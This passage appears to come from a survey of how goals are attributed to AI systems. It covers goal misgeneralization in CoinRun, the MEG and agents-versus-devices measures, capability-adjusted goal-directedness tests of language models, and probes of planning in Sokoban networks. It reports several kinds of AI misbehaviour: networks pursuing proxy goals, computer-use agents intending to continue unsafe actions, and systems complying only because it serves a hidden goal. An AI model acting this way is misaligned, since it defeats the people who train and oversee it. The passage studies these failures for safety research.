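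One of their examples shows how closely beliefs and goals are connected. A system needs to succeed only once. Its first step either succeeds and leads to place X, or fails and leads to place Y, but the system can't tell which has happened. From then on, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. Even if X is nine times as likely as Y, the system should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. Someone who saw it choose B could say that it believes it is probably in X but doesn't need a second success, or simply that it believes it is in Y.

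The interpretation theorems show only that some goal always fits a system, not that goals depend on the observer, as is sometimes claimed. McGregor and colleagues say their framework cannot yet rank interpretations, and they doubt it would often be useful to explain a real system by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a simple video game, is a more realistic case in which several goals fit. A character starts at the left of each level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to get there reliably.

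At least three goals explain this equally well, and they make different predictions about levels the network has not seen:

| Goal | Training levels | Coin in a random place | End wall that the character can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the far right | Goes to the coin | Has no reason to pass through unless the coin is beyond |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the far right | Goes to the far right | Stops at the wall |
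| Go right | Goes to the far right | Goes to the far right | Keeps going |
| What the network did | Went to the far right | Generally ignored the coin and went to the far right | Kept going in all 114 cases |

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to "move right". They call this goal misgeneralization, because the network kept its skill at getting past obstacles but used it to pursue the wrong goal.

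The network was an actor-critic system, and its two parts seemed to have different goals. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. "Reach the wall" therefore describes the critic's goal fairly well, while "go right" describes the actor's. The goal attributed to the network depends on which part is meant.

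The network did collect many of the misplaced coins. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, their network got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought the network's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the remaining difference. Langosco and colleagues compared their own network with an estimate of how often the character would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their network still did slightly better than that, so the coin may have had a small influence.

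Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, were testing a proprietary method for fixing the problem. Their program used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. The training levels did not distinguish between these rewards, so a person looked at an example of each and chose the coin, which supplied one bit of information. After further training on that reward, the program got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. A version that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42 percent.

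### Choosing the test levels

A test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares a true goal with a proxy goal that the system might learn instead. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is roughly of this kind when the true goal is to get the coin and the proxy is to go to the right end. Running more such levels would not show which goal the network has.

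The same definition helps explain how a policy can still pursue the wrong goal after training. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and that a policy pursuing the proxy earns nothing on those levels but gets the best possible return on the rest. Its average return is then at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely.

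How many distinguishing levels a network needs depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins elsewhere too. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three maze games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing, while in the third, 1 percent was enough.

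The proposed remedy is to have a second program choose the training levels, picking those where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the program will keep putting the cheese away from the corner. In theory, a policy that does nearly as well as possible against this program will be close to optimal on any mix of the available levels. Existing versions did better than ordinary training in most of the experiments, but they could still fail when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one were very rare.

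This guarantee applies only to levels that the designer's software can produce, and only if the reward is reliable on those levels. An evaluator who doesn't control the training also has to think of the rival goal before choosing a test for it. Moving the coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from "go right", but Langosco and colleagues needed another test, with a wall that the character could pass through, to distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall".

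### Ruling out trivial goals

Some goal always fits a system, but Abel and colleagues' premise also requires that nothing about the system itself makes one goal fit better than another. An observer could compare fits by intervening on the system, or by judging which goal is simpler or more useful for prediction, but each method requires the observer to make a further choice.

The most useful way to test whether a system has a goal is to intervene on its surroundings. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat turns the heating up while the broken one keeps outputting 20 degrees. This rules out "keep the room at 20" as the broken one's goal, at least if its sensors work and it has the information it needs to respond. "Output 20" still fits its behaviour, but only restates it. Abel and Ho describe a similar method that psychologists use on rats. Experimenters move the water in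 a maze, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal and not just following a habit.

But interventions test a goal only together with assumptions about beliefs and planning. Someone could insist that the CoinRun network wants the coin and believes the real coin is always at the far right, so any coin in the middle must be fake. This is consistent with everything the network did when the coin moved. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, offer some evidence on this. They let an expert program take over whenever a CoinRun network was unusually unsure which move to make. This happened most often at the far right wall and rarely when the network reached a coin in the middle.

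One explanation they suggest is that the network realises at the wall that there is no coin. A less generous explanation is that training episodes always ended there, so the network never had to choose what to do next. Their further experiments suggest that the network's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which would make the story about fake coins hard to believe. A later section discusses evidence from inside networks.

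The observer also has to decide which interventions are fair. Almost any system will fail in a strange enough environment. For example, a mouse that doesn't reach its cheese underwater may still want it. Langosco and colleagues deal with this by requiring the system to still act capably in the new environment, but whether it does depends partly on what it is supposed to be doing.

Simplicity is more useful when the observer has already fixed the planner. If we assume that the CoinRun network is competent, "go right" is a better explanation than "go right on the levels tested so far and left on all others", although both fit the data. Without that assumption, simplicity doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's useless pairs. Simplicity also depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible pair is the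 single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore consider only reasonable languages, but how to define a reasonable language is itself an open problem.

Requiring a goal to help predict behaviour rules out the zero reward, because a goal that fits every possible behaviour predicts nothing. It also rules out interpreting a thermostat as believing that it must output 20 or fail forever. That interpretation predicts the next output only because the observer copied the behaviour into it. Dennett made the same objection to attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern.

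Some goal attributions do much better. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 networks to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some learned to find one object, and others to find two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each network in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. The training did not require these choices to follow any consistent pattern.

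They gave each object one score for each network, and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

For example, a difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of choosing A. They worked out the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often, while guessing would be right in about half. A network that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses could not have fitted this pattern, so the result could have turned out otherwise. The scores therefore describe something about the networks that a list of past choices does not.

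The networks tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. But a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it generalised by colour. An observer who knew only the training reward could not have reliably predicted either result.

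An observer who uses a goal to make predictions still has to decide what to predict and how to describe it. Brown and Young described the networks' choices in terms of coloured shapes, and someone interested in the networks' exact routes through the maze would need more than 24 scores. The observer also has to choose what to compare the goal's predictions with. "Go right" predicts the CoinRun network's next move much better than chance, but a copy of the network's parameters would predict the probability of every move exactly. These decisions affect whether the goal is worth mentioning, but they don't make "reach the coin" a good prediction of where the network will go once the coin has moved.

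## How measures of goal-directedness depend on the frame

Some measures of goal-directedness score how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, compared with a mechanical description of the system or random guessing. They give exact numbers, but only after the observer has decided which system to measure, what its options are and which goals to consider. The same behaviour can get very different scores depending on those decisions.

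### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They compare two families of hypotheses, modelled on Dennett's physical and intentional stances. A device hypothesis lists which output follows each input. An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each family starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

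P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs under the agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals, and M_device is the same average over the device hypotheses.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. There are only four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon. Both kinds of hypothesis allow for some departures, from the rule for devices and from the best move for agents.

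The table gives a penalty for how badly each family predicted the moves, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
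| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92 percent) |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1. The result for the random path is less meaningful because both families did worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would give a penalty of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. The calculation classifies the triangle as a device only because it has no third option.

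Another path shows how much the result depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The device penalty was 64.49. The agent penalty was 92.14 if agents must keep the same goal throughout, which makes the triangle a device, but only 30.30 if they may occasionally change goals, which makes it almost certainly an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

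They also considered a more general version, in which the devices include every computable rule and a rule's weight halves with each extra bit in its description. But a computable rule can contain a planner and a goal, so for any agent hypothesis, some device explains the behaviour nearly as well. Penalising devices for computing time as well weakens this effect, but then everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning takes. They suggested correcting this by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, but nothing about the observed system determines how large the correction should be.

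Under this approach, a frozen policy can easily count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, and they think this makes it a borderline case.

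Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to judging agency by how much a goal compresses the description of a system's behaviour. First, the method fails when very few behaviours are possible. If a mouse chooses only once between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be, so mentioning cheese cannot shorten it. Second, the method uses only what the system actually does, so it may mistake accidental success for agency, as with a rock that blocks a pipe. The first problem shrinks as the system acts more often and in more varied situations. More observation helps with the second only if someone also changes what the system's actions lead to.

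McGregor and colleagues see their own theorem as a further challenge. If every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal in some imagined environment, being optimal for something cannot distinguish agents from devices. The grid-world test avoids this problem by allowing only four goals, and the general version by penalising complicated ones. That seems reasonable, but the result then depends on which goals are allowed or how complicated goals are penalised.

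### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a matter of degree and doesn't sort systems into two classes. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information on which a decision depends, and |D| is the number of options. The maximum runs over a set of reference policies π*, which represent what a system pursuing U might do at different levels of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy avoids assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, a reference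 policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is larger for more competent systems.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it heads for the cheese with probability 0.8.

1. The best-fitting reference policy also heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. This means odds of 4 to 1, so e^(2β) = 4 and β is about 0.69.
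2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50.
3. Under random guessing it is ln 0.5, or −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, the best reference policy predicts every move with certainty, so the mouse's score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

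MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. Simpler methods lack this property. If β were fixed at 1, for example, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability of the perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018. Multiplying the utility by a negative number doesn't change MEG either, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG is meant to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. One can distinguish the two by giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

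The minimum MEG is 0, which a policy scores by acting at random. The upper bound is the sum of log |D| over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only best or the only worst policy for the utility function. The bound therefore depends on how many options the observer lists for each decision. If the observer decides that the perfect mouse could also have stayed where it was, the mouse has three options instead of two, and its score rises from 0.69 to 1.10 (ln 3), although it behaves as before.

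### Which goal to measure

If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables and search for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest score. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. A wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

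One experiment added random moves to a good policy. With a 10 percent chance of a random move at each step, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. With a 50 percent chance, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The true reward probably scores so much lower because of the cliff. A few random steps beside it lose so much reward that a far more random policy could earn the same return by avoiding random moves there, and MEG uses that policy as its prediction.

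In the other experiment, they made the task easier by adding goal squares and measured the best policy for each version.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal region grew, because more policies do well with a larger region, which makes doing well weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. The other score stayed high because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like a system whose goal was to reach only those. That score is only a lower bound, because it came from a search over the settings of a small neural network. With a single goal square, the search did worse than the true reward, which a perfect search could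 not do.

The choice of target variables can matter even more. Consider a thermostat that is stuck on, in a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm when the thermostat acts. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room too hot. The paper doesn't cover this case, but its formula gives the following scores:

| Goal | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| A comfortable room | 0.69 | 0 |
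| The hottest possible room | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outputting "on" | 0 | 0.69 |

A search over every utility function of the room's temperature would give the stuck thermostat the maximum score, since always heating is the best way to make a room hot. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the targets include the system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would reveal little. An observer can also get a score that is too low by leaving out the variable the system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

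The score also depends on the situations in which the system acts. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have scores arbitrarily far apart if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

### A slippery floor and a wire

MacDermott and colleagues treat the mouse's direction of travel as its decision. They don't calculate what happens if the boundary moves, but this is easy to do with their formula. Suppose the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time always pushes off toward it, but the slippery floor sends it the wrong way one time in five. If the system includes the floor's effect, its output is the direction of travel and its MEG is 0.19. If the boundary is at the mouse's feet, the output is the direction in which the mouse pushes. The mouse always pushes toward the cheese, which is the only best choice, so MEG is 0.69. MEG therefore depends on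 where the boundary is drawn, even when the mouse, the floor and the path stay the same.

Moving the boundary on the input side also changes the score. Suppose the floor is dry, but the mouse's nose is wrong one time in five and the mouse always follows it. If the nose is part of the system, the input is the position of the cheese and the score is 0.19. If the nose is outside, the input is the smell signal and the score is 0.69.

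This doesn't make the score arbitrary. A mouse that pushes in the wrong direction one time in five on a dry floor may leave the same tracks as the mouse that slips, but it scores 0.19 even with the boundary at its feet, so someone who records the pushes can tell the two apart. As with the robot and its arm, the mouse and the mouse plus the floor may be different systems, but "this mouse scores 0.19" is incomplete unless the speaker says where the mouse ends. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, which puts whatever the agent can't change at will outside it, the slipping mouse would score 0.69.

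A wire is a harder case. Suppose a controller in a robotic mouse detects the cheese and always sends the correct command, "left" or "right", along a wire to the wheels. If we draw the system's boundary around only the wire, its input is the command and its output is the signal that reaches the wheels. Copying the command is the only policy that always gets the robot to the cheese, so the wire scores 0.69, as much as a perfect mouse. Excluding the wire's output from the targets doesn't lower this score, because the goal is to reach the cheese.

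The wire would fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test. If someone crosses the connections at the wheels, the wire keeps copying commands and the robot drives away from the cheese. MEG stays at 0.69, because the wire's output is now always the worst possible one.

The agents-and-devices calculation doesn't reliably classify the wire as a device either. Suppose the wire carries ten "left" and ten "right" commands without a mistake. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of no errors in n attempts is 1/(n + 1). The hypothesis that the wire wants to reach the cheese then gives the record a probability of 1/21. Device hypotheses like those in the grid world treat the response to each command separately, which gives 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability that the wire is an agent is then about 85 percent. If the observer replaces those device hypotheses with the single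 rule "copy the input", again with an unknown error rate, this rule also gives 1/21, and the probability that the wire is an agent drops to 50 percent.

The wire's MEG score is better read as evidence that some part of the robot is directing it toward the cheese. But the score doesn't show which part, and finding out requires changing what the wire's signals do. MacDermott and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of MEG compared with the causal test, and suggest that calculating MEG after such interventions might fix it. An advantage of MEG is that nobody has to label some variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, the causal procedure finds an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables, whereas MEG is the same either way.

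### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every policy does equally well at getting cheese, so even wandering at random is optimal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is 0 if its decisions have no causal influence on the utility, which covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so the theorem shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This reply isn't very convincing, because a score of 0 always means that the goal predicts the behaviour no better than chance. The example does expose a limit, though, since a hungry mouse that searches every corner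 of the maze also scores 0 for getting cheese. To detect the search, an observer would have to measure something the mouse can affect, such as how much of the maze it has visited.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem applies depends on how one formalises the situation. They are right about the theorem, because a modeller could still draw arrows from the mouse's choice to its path and from its path to the utility. But MEG is 0 either way. If every policy has the same expected utility, the only reference policy is the random one, which predicts no better than chance. A stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move also scores 0, because it has only one option and log 1 is 0.

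The theorem doesn't help with Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. It might also accept cream cheese. If two of these goals call for the same moves in every situation the observer measures, they get the same MEG score. New situations can distinguish some goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but there is always a more detailed goal to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to settle the question would be impractical outside toy examples.

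A related theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes final goals even harder to identify. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the distant outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square is at least as goal-directed toward its position as toward the cheese. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, because signs of them should appear early. But a high score for reaching the square doesn't show that the mouse wants to be there for its own sake.

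Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's policy depends on the other's, whereas MEG assumes one decision maker in an environment that doesn't adapt to it. Game theory can handle such cases by looking for policies that are best responses to each other, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

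They also say that the causal graph for the two mice contains cycles, which would prevent the usual calculations. The cycles seem to come partly from the example's setup, in which the mice decide simultaneously yet observe each other's decisions. If each mouse saw only the other's previous move, the graph of moves would have no cycle. The observer could then treat the second mouse's current policy as part of the environment and calculate MEG for the first. But that score would hold only until the second mouse changed its policy. The theorem about causal influence doesn't resolve this objection either, since both mice affect who gets the cheese.

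Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They accept that it may still be useful if people state their modelling assumptions and apply it only where those assumptions are appropriate. Their position is weaker than their title suggests. Two people who calculate MEG with the same boundary, options and target should get the same number, and that number depends on what the system does.

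### Measuring effort against ability

MEG gives a low score to a mouse that wants cheese but is bad at finding it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the capabilities it has:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

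R_actual is the system's average return, R_random is the average return of a random policy, and R_capable is the best average return that a system with the same relevant capabilities could achieve. For example, if towers built at random average 15 cm, a model's towers average 16.2 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 16.8 cm, then GD is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A system with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

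The difficult part is finding R_capable. Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks separately and used simulations to predict how well it should do on the whole task. In one task, a language model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The simulation added errors from this test to the true heights of all the blocks, picked the two that then seemed tallest and recorded their true combined height.

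Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and to build those towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Another was to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest.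 The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models and not just about each task.

The team also checked two other explanations. Long prompts can make models perform worse, so the team gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length wasn't the main cause in most cases. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what its abilities would allow.

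This measure also depends on a frame, because the observer decides which subtasks represent the system's capabilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score 1 under one division into subtasks and still fail to use some ability that another division would reveal. They also assume that models use their abilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones. If a model underused its abilities equally on both, the measure would underestimate those abilities and the score would be too high. An online commentary, *GDM paper*, adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly, and that the best models already scored over 95 percent, leaving little room to detect improvements in later models.

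On the slippery floor, the mouse's score depends on which capabilities the observer assumes it has. With a return of 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, a random mouse averages 0.5 and this mouse averages 0.8. If the observer counts slipping as a limit on what the mouse can do, the best possible average is also 0.8, and the mouse scores 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. If the observer assumes the mouse could reach the cheese every time, the best possible average is 1, and the mouse scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The wire in the robotic mouse scores 1, so this measure doesn't exclude it either.

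Separating effort from ability is still useful in practice. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested language models that operate computers on tasks where carrying on was unsafe or made no sense. Two small models showed an intention to carry on in 84.4 and 88.8 percent of cases, but completed the undesirable action in only 21.1 and 17.7 percent. Counting only completed actions would have made them look much safer than they were.

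A low score may also mean that the system is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring blocks early could therefore score low on building towers because it is trying hard to be brief. High scores are ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a different goal may do what people ask because doing so serves its own goal.

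## Whether looking inside the network settles the question

Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and measures based on behaviour give different scores in different frames. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by finding a system's goal inside the network, mainly with two methods. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict something, such as the system's next move, from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. In a causal intervention, they change some activations and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. An intervention can show whether the network uses the information that an accurate probe finds in the activations.

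### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network called DRC that learned to play well by model-free reinforcement learning. Nobody gave it a model of the game to search with, but it still behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when it had a few extra steps to compute before its first move.

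Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside such a network. By their definition, a planning system forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their network had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, a probe predicted the direction of the next push that would move a box off it, or "never" if there would be no such push. It gave each of the five possible answers k a score

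l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learned for that answer. The highest score was the prediction. A probe with only 160 weights can hardly solve the puzzle by itself, and a similar probe that received the board instead of the activations did much worse. The network had therefore already computed something about its future moves. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as it continued to compute.

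Adding the same weights, w_k, to a square's activations should make the network act as if answer k were part of its plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The table compares how often the network solved the levels by the long route with these weights added and with random weights of similar size added instead.

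| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the plan. An accurate probe alone would not have shown this, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found with a similar network. Its probe for which box would move next scored 74.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but using the probe to edit the activations had the intended effect on the network's action only 5.5 percent of the time. The probe for box directions scored 86.4, and edits made with it had the intended effect 49.3 percent of the time.

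They also distinguished having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They found a plan but no sign that the network compared the values of different plans, though they had low confidence that it didn't. Bush and colleagues had seen the network start on a blocked route and then replace it, which suggests that it evaluates plans, but their evidence for this consisted of examples.

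Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out what many of the network's weights do. They found that individual activations, which they call path channels, directly represent moves. For example, one is high on squares where a box will move down. The weights extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

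The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also find that its internal values differ from its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the values in the path channels include no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because a short path connects box and target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one.

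Someone who only watched the network's behavior might have said that it wants to save steps. The internal evidence gives a different explanation, but it doesn't determine whether the preference for short routes belongs to the goal or to the way the network plans. Armstrong and Mindermann described this same choice of inner boundary.

### Training a classifier to detect goals

These studies looked for a particular kind of plan in a particular game. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a classifier that could detect goal-directedness in general. They reasoned that a policy trained on sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, has to look further ahead than one trained on dense rewards. One version of their measure is

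G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward)

where each probability is the chance of getting policy π by picking a random reward of that kind and finding a near-optimal policy for it. If the two kinds are equally common and a classifier is 80 percent sure that a policy came from a sparse reward, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Xu and Rivera tried this on Taxi, a simple game about picking up and delivering a passenger. They trained 50 policies with rewards on about 1 percent of the states and 50 with rewards on all of them, and classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups using only the policies. But when they took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They regarded this as evidence that the classifiers were not generalising properly.

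They also trained a classifier on activations from two fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model made by Meta. They fine-tuned both copies on maths problems, computing the loss, or training error, from one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text for one copy and from every token for the other. The classifier then ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of problems in the expected order, with one-token models as the most "sparse", followed by ten-token and then all-token models.

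This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but it's hard to see why either would produce a more goal-directed model. The average loss on a random token is the same as the average loss over all tokens, so both copies were learning the same task, one from noisier feedback. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary and acknowledge that, outside toy examples, nobody has a set of known goal-directed networks for testing a classifier.

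Rajcic and Søgaard object to this approach for a related reason. The designers of a probe pick examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the probe will generalise from them. If the designers assume that sparse training produces goals, the probe learns to detect sparse training, and its results depend on that assumption. Two systems could also pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even if it represents only "something yellow".

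Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This isn't strong evidence against probing, because most probes use the activations of a single network. Raw weights are harder to interpret, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes.

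### Moving the cheese inside the network

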